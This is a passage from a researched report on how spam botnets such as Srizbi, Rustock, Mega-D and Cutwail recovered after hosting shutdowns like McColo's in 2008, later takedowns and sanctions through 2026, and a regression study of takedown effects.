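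One Slashdot reader asked why the criminals hadn't sent a hard drive to Russia by courier. Another replied that the bots would accept commands only from certain computers, so the old controllers had to come back online first. This fits Stewart's finding that most Rustock bots had McColo's numerical addresses written into their code. While McColo was connected, Rustock bots that contacted the old address received an update directing them to a Russian server instead.

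The update reached only part of the botnet. Each PC had to contact the controller to get it, and Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* explains that many were switched off at the time. The length of the connection therefore mattered more for reaching bots than for copying data. A few hours on a Saturday would have missed most office PCs.

The new Russian server may not have been reachable from everywhere. Slashdot readers using two American providers, Qwest and AT&T, could not connect to it and suspected that the providers were blocking it. These reports are anecdotal, but if the readers were right, Rustock's operators had moved from one fixed address that could be cut off to another.

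### How a stranded bot could find a new controller

Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and a network has to announce that it carries traffic for that address. If the malware contains only its controller's numerical address, the bots lose contact with the controller once no network announces it. The operator must then either get the same address back online, as happened through TeliaSonera, or infect PCs again.

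A domain name is more flexible because the bot looks up the current address each time. An operator who loses a server can rent another and point the name at it, which may take less than an hour. But the registrar, the company that sold the name, can suspend it, which cuts off every bot that has no other way to reach the operator.

A domain-generation algorithm is a routine in malware that computes new domain names where bots look for a controller. It typically combines the date with a number stored in the malware, so every bot produces the same list on the same day. The operator can compute the list too, and registers one of the names in advance. Researchers who work out the algorithm can also compute the list, but to keep the operator out they have to register every name on each new list.

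| What the bot contains | What the operator needs | What a defender has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed address | The same address back online | Persuade every network not to carry it |
| Fixed domain name | A new server and a changed record | Get the registrar to suspend the name |
| Domain-generation algorithm | One name from the current list | Take every name on every list |

Soon after the shutdown, Stewart used this kind of reasoning to predict what would happen to the two largest botnets at McColo. Computerwoche's *Hosting firm takedown bags 500,000 bots* reports his view that Rustock's bots looked lost for good because they had no fallback, while Srizbi's operators might regain theirs through backup domain names. He was right about the malware, but the TeliaSonera connection gave Rustock's operators another way to reach their bots. Without it, their recovery would have taken as long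 as infecting a new set of PCs.

### The contest over Srizbi's domain names

Srizbi's operators kept all their controllers in one building and one block of addresses, which Stern called a critical error. When McColo went offline, their bots began trying the backup domain names.

FireEye, a security company, had taken the malware apart and worked out how it generated domain names. *Spam levels likely to rise as Srizbi botnet comes back to life* (2009) reproduces part of FireEye's explanation, which lists a "magic number" in the program and a version of the date among the algorithm's inputs. The algorithm produced meaningless names such as qpqduqud.com. FireEye registered these names before the operators could, so bots that tried them found no instructions.

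On 18 November, FireEye announced that it had detected more than 450,000 stranded bots (Prince, 2008, *Botnet Operators Likely to Change Tactics in Wake of McColo*). *Srizbi botnet flounders after McColo shutdown* (Dunn, 2008) describes this figure as a count of internet addresses. Since one home PC can use several addresses in a week, the number of machines was probably a good deal lower. Stern had counted 140,000 addresses on an average day in 2008, though he considered this a minimum because his sensor detected only some of the bots.

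FireEye bought "a couple hundred" domain names, then stopped because it could not afford to continue, according to Fengmin Gong, its chief security content officer (Keizer, 2008, *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*). The operators then registered the five names in the next cycle, and the bots reconnected late on Tuesday 25 November, exactly two weeks after the shutdown.

It is unclear why FireEye needed so many names. Softpedia says the algorithm produced four a day, or 56 in two weeks, and the three-day cycle Gong described may mean fewer. FireEye may have bought names well in advance, or different releases of the malware may have contained different magic numbers and so produced different lists.

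The domain names had cost little so far. In the mailing-list thread that Kelly had joined, Eric Brunner-Williams put the wholesale price at $6 a name, plus fees. At that price, 200 names would have cost $1,200, and buying them at the same pace all year would have cost about $31,000. He added that the operators probably weren't even paying with real money. He had written to FireEye to ask how many names it had bought and whether it had told the registrars why, but had received no reply. He thought the rules for selling domain names should let defenders register such names for free.

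FireEye would have had to keep paying for domains for as long as the PCs stayed infected, because the operators needed only one gap in the registrations to regain control. Gong said the purchases were meant to allow time to clean the machines, and FireEye was discussing with Microsoft, VeriSign and Network Solutions how to reach the owners of more than 100,000 infected PCs. The companies were also discussing how to pay for future registrations, but by then the operators had their bots back.

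The new controllers first replaced the malware on the bots with a version containing the addresses of servers in Estonia, then sent out a template for Russian-language spam. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that some 100,000 infected machines could have connected to those servers during the roughly 13 hours they were online. Alex Lanstein of FireEye didn't know how many had done so. domain-b's *Spam volume expected to increase with Botnet coming back to life* (2008) gives a figure of at least 50,000.

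The Estonian host was Starline Web Services in Tallinn, which held four of the domain names, according to Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*. Slashdot's *Estonian ISP Shuts Srizbi Back Down, For Now* (2008) reports that Starline lost its connection after Linxtelecom, a large Estonian provider, demanded that it be taken offline. One controller was still running in Frankfurt at the time of The Register's report.

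Lanstein believed that the operators had been testing the bots on Russian speakers and would have moved on to English spam given more time. The second disconnection took less than a day, whereas McColo had stayed online for years despite complaints. But the algorithm still worked, so the operators could try again with other domain names and another host.

### How much of Srizbi came back?

Accounts disagree about whether Srizbi recovered. Stern reports that by early February 2009 it again accounted for 60 percent of spam, its peak share. Stewart wrote in mid-January that it might be gone for good. In 2014, SecurityWeek's *Cybercriminals Attempt to Revive Srizbi Spam Botnet* said the attempt failed.

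Mori and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they followed Srizbi's network fingerprint before and after the McColo shutdown. The older of the two versions they distinguished, which made up nearly all of the botnet, disappeared the day McColo went offline and never came back. The newer version, which had appeared in late October, disappeared the same day and returned about two weeks later, but it was less widespread than the old version had been.

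This fits Keizer's account of the November update. PCs that reached the Estonian servers received a new version, and the rest presumably kept looking for a controller and failed to find one. If so, the difference between the number of PCs running the old version before the shutdown and the number that ran the new one is a rough guide to how many machines the operators lost.

The Tokyo company in the same study received 950,000 spam messages from Srizbi in February, the botnet's highest monthly total after the shutdown. This was about a tenth of its monthly average between April and July 2008. Srizbi accounted for 8 percent of the company's spam, compared with 30 to 45 percent before the shutdown.

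Stern's data and the Tokyo data both show Srizbi rising until February and then collapsing, but Stern's show a near-total recovery while the Tokyo data show a 90 percent loss. The choice of addresses may explain some of the gap, since Stern used SpamCop's spam traps, which are addresses never used for real mail, and Srizbi's share had always varied a lot between places. HITB also reported a spike in spam's share of all mail in early February, which fits Stern's account. But the gap is much bigger than before the shutdown, and IT World Canada reports that MessageLabs had seen no rise in Srizbi's spam in late November. A partial recovery seems more likely than a full one.

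The February collapse had a different cause. On 10 February, Microsoft added Srizbi to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which checks Windows PCs for common infections. Stern reports that the tool removed it from nearly all the infected machines within weeks, and that the operators made no visible attempt to recover the rest. He was writing only six weeks later, but his account is consistent with the Tokyo company's data, in which Srizbi's share of spam fell to 2 percent in March. A rewritten successor, which the security company F-Secure named Pitou, appeared in 2014.

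Srizbi's recovery time depends on whether it is measured by its controllers or its spam output. The controllers were back online after two weeks. The spam output took about 12 weeks to recover if Stern is right, and never recovered if the Tokyo figures are typical.

### Rustock and Mega-D

Rustock came back sooner than Srizbi, but its recovery was uneven. By 26 November, Scoop had quoted MessageLabs as saying that Rustock was "back with a vengeance". Two weeks later, *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* (Hines, 2008) reported Marshal8e6 as saying that it seemed to have gone quiet again. In January, Stewart estimated that it had 130,000 PCs, down from 150,000 the previous April, and said it had struggled greatly to return to normal.

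Rustock's return to 87 percent of its earlier size is surprising because its bots had no fallback. The TeliaSonera connection may have reached more machines than researchers thought, or the operators may have infected new ones. Stewart's estimates can't distinguish between the two because they give the number of PCs in the botnet, not whether they were the same ones. Rustock kept operating until Microsoft seized its controllers in 2011.

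Mega-D took longer to return and came back much stronger. In early December, Marshal8e6 reported that Mega-D's operators had spent three weeks setting up controllers and reconnecting to their bots. The botnet had reached as much as 48 percent of the spam in the company's traps.

That percentage overstates the recovery, because total spam was still only about 40 percent of its September level. Mega-D was sending spam at about 19 percent of September's total volume. eWeek reports that Mega-D ranked second among the world's spam botnets before the shutdown, behind Srizbi, but doesn't give its share, so the published figures don't show whether it had returned to its earlier output.

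Marshal8e6 also found that Mega-D's operators had altered its bots substantially, and that the bots' spam now used templates previously seen with Rustock. Phil Hay, the company's lead threat analyst, thought Mega-D's operators had either copied Rustock's or were working with them, and said they might even be the same people. If the two groups were working together or were the same people, Rustock and Mega-D did not recover independently of each other.

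SecureWorks' estimate of Mega-D's size rose from 35,000 infected PCs in April 2008 to 120,000 in January 2009. Much of that growth may have happened before McColo went offline, because just before the shutdown Mega-D was already sending more spam than Rustock, which Marshal8e6 ranked fifth. Rustock had been four times Mega-D's size in April.

Mega-D's operators lost control again a year later, in November 2009, when FireEye tried to disable all of the botnet's ways of finding a controller at once, before the operators could react. FireEye gathered network traffic recordings and malware samples as evidence against the hosts and domain names involved. hpHosts' *Smashing Mega-d/Ozdok botnet in 24 hours* (2009) reproduces FireEye's announcement that all the major controllers were down.

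FireEye argued that a botnet with several fallbacks is still vulnerable if the operator hasn't implemented all of them properly. *Information Assurance*, a set of Georgetown University course notes from that month, reports that Mega-D's spam nearly stopped. The notes add that its bots also computed new domain names every day, and that FireEye could not keep registering them forever. The operators could regain control as soon as they obtained one of those domains.

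No one had found a command in Mega-D's code that would make the bots remove the malware, and according to the notes, using one would have been illegal. A defender who controls the domain names can therefore keep the bots idle, but cannot clean them without help from the computers' owners or a company like Microsoft.

### The botnets that took over the spam

Stewart's list for January 2009 shows how the market had changed by then. The sizes below are SecureWorks' estimates, from nine months apart.

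| Botnet | Infected PCs, April 2008 | Infected PCs, January 2009 | What happened to its controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | 315,000 | not listed | Back on 25 November, mostly offline again within a day |
| Rustock | 150,000 | 130,000 | Partly moved to Russia on 15 November |
| Mega-D | 35,000 | 120,000 | Back by early December |
| Cutwail | 125,000 | 175,000 | Little affected |
| Gheg | not listed | 50,000 | Effect unclear |
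| Warezov | no longer visible | not listed | Accounts conflict |

Of the botnets with a presence at McColo, Cutwail gained the most clearly, with 40 percent more infected PCs in January than in the previous April. Stewart had listed Warezov at McColo in October, but Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs told Prince that its controllers were elsewhere and that its spam had spiked while the other botnets were down. Warezov may have moved again, or either Stewart or Sergeant may have been mistaken. Asprox, which some accounts also put at McColo, was active again by 21 November, but Sergeant said it had never sent much spam.

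Some botnets with no known link to McColo also did well. Stewart wrote that Xarvester was a minor botnet at the start of 2008 and had apparently picked up a customer or two after the shutdown. By January 2009 it had 60,000 bots and was one of the top senders of spam. Donbot had 125,000 bots and Grum had 50,000, but Stewart did not say whether either had gained from the shutdown.

Bobax, by some counts the largest botnet in April 2008 with 185,000 bots, depended on a single, legitimate hosting provider. That provider shut down the botnet's controllers on 18 December, and Stewart had seen no spam from Bobax since.

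By Google's count, total spam was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, even though Srizbi had almost disappeared. Other botnets must therefore have been sending more spam than before to the businesses that Google protected.

At the Tokyo company, however, other Windows computers had not replaced Srizbi's spam by March 2009. Mori and colleagues counted spam from these computers, most of which were probably bots too, separately from Srizbi's. The other computers sent an average of 12.0 million messages a month between April and July 2008, 9.5 million in January 2009 and 12.2 million in March, so by March they had only returned to their earlier level.

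## Did other hosting shutdowns produce the same recovery times?

Companies measured spam after three other shutdowns, and each time the total returned to normal within about a week. After the McColo shutdown, it stayed down for months. The 2010 shutdown of Troyak, a network that served bank-fraud botnets, also had a longer effect, but researchers counted botnet controllers, not spam. The actions against hosting providers in 2025 and 2026 are harder to compare because most left at least part of the network online.

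### Atrivo, September 2008

Atrivo, a Californian host that also traded as Intercage, went offline on 20 September 2008, about seven weeks before McColo. The effect is usually given as an 8 percent fall in spam. This MessageLabs figure is a change in spam's share of mail, though iTnews' *Intercage demise causes spam levels to fall* presents it as a fall in the number of messages. *Junk Email Declines by 8% During September 2008* (MarkJ, 2008) gives the share as 70.1 percent for September, down 8.1 percent from August.

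That compares two whole months, and Atrivo was online for the first 19 days of September. If legitimate mail was steady, the change means 27 to 35 percent less spam, depending on whether MessageLabs meant percent or percentage points. IronPort's dip after the shutdown lasted three days. If spammers had sent nothing on those days, September's total would have been only 10 percent lower, so most of the decline must have had other causes. For example, people returning from their August holidays would have sent more legitimate mail, which lowers spam's share. MessageLabs credited the shutdown with only part of the decline, and *Spam Trends Down?* (Hines, 2008) noted that other reports had spam still rising.

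IronPort's three days is therefore the best estimate of the recovery time after Atrivo's shutdown, although it came from a product manager's remark and not from a published series. It fits a MessageLabs statement from the time, quoted in the blog post *MessageLabs* (2008), that operators could point their bots at a new controller "in a matter of days".

After Atrivo's takedown, many of the operators who had used it pointed their bots at McColo. Investigators told Spamhaus that many of McColo's controllers had originally been at Atrivo. This move to another host after a takedown is called displacement, and it meant that McColo held more controllers when it went offline in November.

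### 3FN and Real Host, summer 2009

3FN, also known as Pricewert, hosted most or all of the controllers of Cutwail, a botnet that had come through the McColo shutdown almost unharmed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a federal court to close the company. The judge acted on 2 June 2009, and the network went down late on 4 June. On 15 June the court also ordered 3FN's upstream providers and data centres to stop serving it, and it later appointed a receiver to sell 3FN's assets, as the FTC (2010) announced. Spam recovered much faster after the 3FN shutdown than after McColo's, even though McColo never faced a court order, because Cutwail's operators needed only another host.

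Google measured a 30 percent drop in spam followed by a 14 percent climb, according to eWeek. If that climb is relative to the low point, spam was then at about 80 percent of its earlier level. Marshal8e6 measured a 15 percent drop and saw normal levels again the following Tuesday, according to SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*. But "normal" there meant about 90 percent of all e-mail, and a share that high changes little even when spam volume falls substantially. The same problem affects MessageLabs' June figure, which Packet Storm gives as an unchanged 90.4 percent. A 30 percent drop in spam lasting a week would have lowered that monthly figure by less than one percentage point.

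The counts for Cutwail alone are more informative. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) tracks Cutwail spam at one large spam trap. Mail from the newer and busier version of Cutwail stopped for two periods of more than eight hours. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its earlier volume, which Spamhaus attributed to new controllers at other providers. The older version never stopped entirely but showed no sign of recovery. MessageLabs saw a quicker return, to a third of the original level within a few hours. In both sets of data, Cutwail had not recovered in the first few days, when total spam was supposedly almost back to normal.

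Slides by the FTC (2010) describe the impact as hard to measure precisely and report a "significant but temporary drop in spam levels", even though the agency had reason to play up its own success.

Two months later, Cutwail's operators lost a second host, Real Host in Riga, Latvia, which was linked to spam, phishing and bank fraud. Its upstream providers disconnected it on 1 August 2009. Meagher (2009), in *Latvian botnet host canned*, credits the disconnection to TeliaSonera, the network that had briefly carried McColo the previous November. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that MessageLabs measured a 38 percent fall in total spam, which recovered in three days. Muncaster (2009), in *MessageLabs spots resilient new breed of botnets*, reports that Cutwail's activity fell by 90 percent and returned within 48 hours.

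These figures don't fit together well. Virus Bulletin puts Cutwail at 15 to 20 percent of the world's spam, so a 90 percent fall in its output would have cut the total by 14 to 18 percent, less than half of what MessageLabs measured. Other botnets may have had controllers at Real Host too, or Cutwail's share may have been higher in late July. MessageLabs had put it at up to 35 percent in May, according to Help Net Security's *FTC shuts down Cutwail botnet but it makes a comeback*. Also, 1 August was a Saturday, and many infected PCs are in offices and are switched off at weekends, so part of the fall and of the recovery by Tuesday could be the ordinary weekly cycle. MessageLabs also warned that its chart of individual botnets showed a relative index, not spam volume.

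Google's *Q3 spam virus trends from Postini* (2009) also reported that the Real Host shutdown had a much smaller effect than McColo's. The recovery time of two or three days is probably about right, but the 38 percent figure is doubtful.

### Troyak, March 2010

Troyak was an eastern European network that connected at least six smaller hosting companies to the internet. Those companies' customers included many criminals who used Zeus, a software kit for stealing bank passwords. Zeus sold for $300 to $2,000, and each buyer ran a separate botnet, so disconnecting Troyak affected many unrelated operators at once.

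The best data come from ZeusTracker, a site that counted active Zeus controllers. Its founder, Roman Hüssy, gave his figures to Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2010). Troyak's two upstream providers disconnected it on the evening of 9 March 2010.

| When | Zeus controllers online | Share of the earlier count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shutdown | 249 | 100% |
| Evening of 9 March | 181 | 73% |
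| Low point | 149 | 60% |
| 11 March | 191 | 77% |
| About 17 March | 180 | 72% |

Troyak was online again in less than a day through RTCOMM, a Moscow provider, and by 11 March, 42 of the 100 lost controllers were back. Hüssy had at first doubted that the operators would regain control of their infected PCs, because he thought customers of a bulletproof host would not have bothered to keep backup servers elsewhere. He may have been right about the backups, but an operator needed only a short connection to give the PCs a fallback address, as Rustock's operators had done during the weekend McColo was back online. A ZeusTracker researcher called this the main danger in The Register's *One-third of orphaned Zeus botnets find way home* (2010).

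Some operators may have moved their bots before the cut. Robertson (2010), in *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect*, reports that Cisco's researchers saw traffic to the affected controllers spike over the previous weekend, which suggested to them that the criminals may have known the cut was coming. Troyak said it had forgotten to pay its bills.

Over the following week, Troyak's operators tried one network after another as providers kept dropping them. They also broke into servers in Latvia to connect through an academic network, according to CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life*. By the Wednesday of the next week Troyak was down, and a ZeusTracker administrator believed it would stay down because every provider now knew its name. But a new network in St Petersburg, SAINTVPN, had already started carrying some of its traffic.

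The last row of the table is a researcher's count from that article. Troyak and a second network, Group 3, had connected 90 of the 249 controllers, and the other 159 never depended on them. With both networks down, 180 controllers were online, so about 20 were either new or had moved. The number of controllers had not recovered after eight days, whereas total spam recovered in less time after the Atrivo and Real Host shutdowns.

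The number of controllers doesn't measure how many infected PCs the operators got back. Infosecurity Magazine's *Provider takedown guts Zeus infrastructure* quotes Dancho Danchev, a security consultant who thought it was cheaper for a criminal to build a new botnet than to recover the old one. If he was right, the number could return to 249 without the operators regaining most of the stranded PCs.

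### Sanctions and seizures in 2025 and 2026

Governments have taken over much of this work from upstream providers, and they often use sanctions. Sanctions make it illegal to do business with a host but do not disconnect it, so the host has time to move its network to another company.

Each independent network on the internet has an autonomous system number (ASN), under which it announces the addresses it carries. A host that controls its own address ranges can move them mostly through paperwork, by registering a new company, obtaining a new ASN and announcing the same ranges under it. Customers keep their addresses, so bots with a fixed controller address don't lose contact. Getting a new ASN takes two to five business days, according to CISA's *Bulletproof Defense*, a joint advisory by American and allied agencies. The figure appears in Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof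 hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

**Stark Industries** shows how little sanctions can interrupt. The European Union sanctioned this host and its Moldovan owners on 20 May 2025 for supporting Russian cyberattacks. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) traced the preparations in public registry records:

- Most transfers of Stark's Russian address ranges to a new Moscow company took place on 13 April, five weeks before the sanctions.
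- On 8 May, Moldovan journalists published a leaked list naming the owners.
- By 16 May, Stark's main ASN belonged to a company three days old.
- On 29 May, the business took the name THE.Hosting, and on 24 June a Dutch company called WorkTitans had a new ASN for it.

Recorded Future, a security company, concluded that there had been "no significant or lasting disruption". ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* independently measured scanning with honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Scanning from the old ASN continued through the summer and faded after August, while scanning from the new one began on 5 August and peaked in November and December at over two million sessions a month. GreyNoise, which runs a similar sensor network, also saw a "seamless migration", according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks*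 (2026).

On 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of breaking the sanctions. The investigators described the Dutch company as a front for the sanctioned owners, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). One of the men denied that the transfer was meant to evade sanctions and said the hardware and customers had moved before the sanctions appeared.

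ELLIO expected the scanning to stop that day, but it saw about 20 attacking addresses on the 18th, 28 on the 19th and 32 on the 20th, which it called the normal rate. By 26 May about a third of the address ranges it had recently seen in use were offline, and none of them had reappeared under another ASN. ELLIO's counts are too small to show how much of the host's business survived. It believed that at least some of the scanning came from a customer unconnected with the attacks in the news, so the seized servers may have been used for something other than scanning.

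**Aeza**, a Russian host, moved faster after the US Treasury sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. Silent Push, a security company, found that a new ASN belonging to a company called Hypercore was created on 10 July. By 20 July, some of Aeza's address ranges were moving there, and the new ASN held about 2,100 addresses. Silent Push didn't say what share of Aeza's network this was, and it couldn't tell whether Hypercore was Aeza under another name or a close partner. Nothing in its data shows that customers were offline in between.

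**Virtualine** is the most recent case. The FBI seized its main domain name, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, dated 27 October 2026. Dutch police also took dozens of physical servers, which held hundreds of virtual ones, and data on more than 3,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*. Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain, whose author claimed that the company could rebrand and carry on in a day or less.

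Silent Push told Help Net Security that parts of the network were still reachable, but that few other networks still carried its routes. *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026) reports that the analysis company TRM Labs also called the operation a disruption, not a shutdown. Virtualine had been selling a "protection plan" that promised to move a customer's server to an unrelated shell company after a police request. In *The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, a post on the security newsletter AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) found no evidence a week after the operation that the plan had restored any customers. Wes added that customers with their own backups and money could rebuild elsewhere without Virtualine, so the host and its customers may recover at different speeds.

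Reports on three other hosts describe the action taken against them but do not measure what followed. The United States sanctioned Zservers, which served ransomware gangs, nearly five months before it sanctioned Aeza (The Hacker News, 2025). The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* announced sanctions on the Russian host Media Land in November 2025 and predicted that they would "inhibit" its customers. The Dutch host CrazyRDP may have been the only one of the three to go offline. An anonymous forum post, *Operation Endgame 3.0 took down 1025 servers including CrazyRDP*, describes its "likely seizure" and says that it was still offline two days later.

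### The cases side by side

The table includes every host above, with McColo for comparison. Only the rows for 2008 to 2010 cover complete disconnections whose effects were measured.

| Host | Date and action | What was counted | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo | Sept 2008, offline | Total spam (IronPort) | Not published | 3 days |
| McColo | Nov 2008, upstream providers cut it off | Total spam (Google) | 70% | 18–20 weeks |
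| 3FN | June 2009, court order | Total spam (Marshal8e6) | 15% | About a week |
| 3FN | Same | Spam from newer Cutwail (Spamhaus) | 100%, for hours | A quarter back after 5 days |
| Real Host | Aug 2009, upstream providers cut it off | Total spam (MessageLabs) | 38% | 3 days |
| Troyak | March 2010, upstream providers cut it off | Zeus controllers (ZeusTracker) | 40% | 72% of earlier count after 8 days |
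| Zservers | Early 2025, sanctions | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stark Industries | May 2025, sanctions | Scanning (ELLIO) | None visible | Moved to new ASN Aug–Oct |
| Aeza | July 2025, sanctions | Address ranges (Silent Push) | None visible | On a new ASN within 19 days |
| CrazyRDP | Late 2025, likely seizure | Whether it was reachable (forum post) | Offline | Still offline after 2 days |
| Media Land | Nov 2025, sanctions | Nothing | Unknown | Unknown |
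| THE.Hosting (formerly Stark) | May 2026, 800 servers seized | Scanning (ELLIO) | None visible | A third of ranges still offline after 8 days |
| Virtualine | Oct 2026, domain and servers seized | Visibility of its routes (Silent Push) | "Very low" | No restored customer shown after a week |

Much of the difference between McColo and the spam cases of 2009 comes from how many botnets each host served. A shutdown can't reduce spam by more than the share that the affected botnets send. Losing Cutwail alone could cut spam by at most about a third, even by MessageLabs' highest estimate. Spamhaus made the same point when it explained why the 3FN shutdown barely changed its total counts. The McColo shutdown had hit the controllers of the top five or six botnets at once.

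Recovery was probably also slower because several large botnets depended on the same host. When one botnet fails, spammers can rent another the same day. With Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D all down, there was less spare capacity to rent, and the remaining botnets had to infect more PCs before total spam could return. Nobody measured spare capacity directly, so this is inferred from the growth of Cutwail and other botnets that winter.

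Preparation also mattered. In *Grading Rogue ISP Takedowns in Botnet Fight* (Prince, 2010), Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs said the McColo shutdown was the most effective because McColo hosted the largest botnet, Srizbi, and because Srizbi's programmers had planned badly for losing their host. Operators then improved the code their bots used to find a new controller. One botnet began to disguise its controller's address, so that a researcher who looked up the domain name would see the wrong one. The claim that the McColo shutdown taught spammers to prepare rests mostly on statements from Sergeant, who knew the malware well, and his colleagues. Cutwail's measured recovery within hours or days fits this claim, but Cutwail had also been little affected in 2008, so its operators may have been better prepared all along.

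Cutwail's operators apparently did not spread their servers across several hosts. Most or all of its controllers were at 3FN in June 2009, and two months later the loss of Real Host cut its activity by 90 percent. If both figures are right, the operators had become quick at moving but had gone from one main host to another, so they still depended on a single provider. Troyak's customers don't seem to have spread their servers well either, since more than half of the lost controllers were still missing two days after Troyak was cut off.

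Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, describes current hosts that rent disposable virtual servers from ordinary cloud companies so that they can reroute traffic quickly after a seizure (*A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*). That would spread the machines widely, but Intel 471 gives no measured downtimes. The hosts' network connections may be less spread out than their servers. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* names one German company as an upstream provider to Virtualine, Aeza, Railnet and other suspect hosts. Cutting off hosts at that level might resemble the McColo shutdown more than seizing a single host would, though a host with a second upstream provider would survive it.

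The cases in the table are also a selected group. Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their ASNs in the year to October 2026, and only a handful of hosts have published accounts of what happened afterwards. Journalists and security companies write up shutdowns when something striking follows, such as a collapse in spam or a return within days. They would rarely report on hosts that closed quietly and whose customers gave up, or on shutdowns that didn't change anything people were counting. Short recovery times are common among the published cases, but those cases may not be typical of the rest.

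## What do statistical comparisons of many botnet takedowns show?

Most botnet takedowns reduced spam for a few weeks at most, according to the largest statistical comparison, which covers 12 takedowns between 2008 and 2013. Only two were followed by a substantial fall in spam that lasted six weeks, and both involved physically seizing the servers. The comparison uses the same data and method for every takedown, unlike the separate reports on McColo, 3FN and Troyak. But its figures for McColo disagree with nearly every other record, so its results for individual takedowns deserve caution.

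### One spam trap over ten years

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of a single spam trap that received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses between 2005 and 2014. The researchers traced senders to 260 internet providers, which held over 80 percent of the main broadband markets in 60 countries.

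They measure a provider's "wickedness", which is the number of its addresses that send spam divided by its number of subscribers. If a provider has a million subscribers and 500 of its addresses send spam to the trap on an average day, its wickedness is 0.05 percent. Dividing by subscribers makes large and small providers comparable. Averaging the daily counts over a week reduces the double counting caused by changing addresses.

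Wickedness is usually steady from week to week, but it sometimes jumps enormously. At one provider in Pakistan, it rose 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown could easily mistake such a jump for an effect of the takedown, or miss a real effect that the jump hides. The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome.

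### How the regression works

The regression predicts each provider's wickedness, *W*, from its level the week before:

> ln *W* (this week) = *b* × ln *W* (last week) + other factors + takedown terms + random error

The other factors include the country's income per person, the provider's position in the internet's network, and the previous week's spam in the same region. *b* is between 0.976 and 0.994, depending on the period, so last week's level almost determines this week's. The model without takedowns accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, but 58 percent if last week's level is also left out.

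Each takedown adds seven terms to the equation, one for the week it happened and one for each of the next six. Each term is nonzero only in its own week, so its coefficient measures how far spam that week departed from what the rest of the equation predicts. Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient of *c* multiplies the spam level by e^*c*. The researchers added up the coefficients to get the effect over six weeks, counting any that were not statistically significant as zero.

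The last column below is calculated from the two before it and gives the factor by which the level changed after the first week, with "not significant" treated as no change. "Cut off" means that someone broke the bots' contact with their controllers without seizing the servers.

| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks | Change after the first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, Nov 2008 | Cut off | −17.4% | +44.6% | × 1.75 |
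| Mariposa, Dec 2009 | Control taken over remotely | +35.8% | +34.8% | × 0.99 |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Cut off | Not significant | −3.5% | × 0.97 |
| Spamit.com, Oct 2010 | Closed itself | Not significant | +6.1% | × 1.06 |
| Bredolab (with Spamit.com), Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% | × 0.94 |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% | × 1.08 |
| Coreflood (with Rustock), April 2011 | Cut off | −7.3% | +13.8% | × 1.23 |
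| Kelihos, Sept 2011 | Cut off | +6.4% | +31.6% | × 1.24 |
| Kelihos variant, April 2012 | Cut off | Not significant | +30.1% | × 1.30 |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% | × 0.90 |
| Grum (with Hermes-Carberp), July 2012 | Cut off | −11.3% | +49.4% | × 1.68 |
| Virut, Jan 2013 | Cut off | −21.7% | +113.8% | × 2.73 |

The number of spam sources fell in the first week after six of the takedowns, but it was still down after six weeks in only two of those cases, Bredolab and Rustock. It was also down six weeks after the Waledac takedown, but only slightly, and it had not fallen in the first week. Of the seven takedowns that cut off a botnet without seizing its servers, six had more spam sources after six weeks than the model predicted, and the median change was a 32 percent increase.

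The effects also varied by location. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, wickedness was much lower in South America but higher in the rest of the world. In the Czech Republic, it nearly doubled in the six weeks after the Bredolab takedown, one of the two successes. Edwards and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that botnets may move, since an operator who loses PCs in one region has a reason to infect more elsewhere.

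Spam fell a great deal between 2010 and 2014, but they concluded that takedowns were probably not the main reason. They pointed instead to better filtering, and to rules that Visa tightened for merchants after researchers found that a handful of banks handled most spam sales.

### McColo's result against the volume records

In the McColo row, the coefficient for the first week is −0.19, the natural logarithm of 0.826, because a fall of 17.4 percent leaves 82.6 percent of the expected level. All seven coefficients sum to +0.37, which corresponds to a rise of 44.6 percent. The coefficients for the later weeks must therefore add up to +0.56, equivalent to multiplying the level by about 1.75.

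If this is right, about 45 percent more addresses per subscriber were sending spam by 23 December 2008 than would have been if McColo had stayed online. But Symantec measured spam that day at 80 percent of its earlier volume, and Google measured it at about 77 percent a month later.

Most of the disagreement is about the first week. Spamhaus saw a 60 percent fall in attempts to deliver spam, more than three times the fall in the regression. If spam had dropped to 40 percent of its earlier level and then grown by the regression's factor of 1.75, it would have reached 70 percent after six weeks, fairly close to Symantec's 80 percent. The regression's rebound is therefore plausible, but its starting level is much too high.

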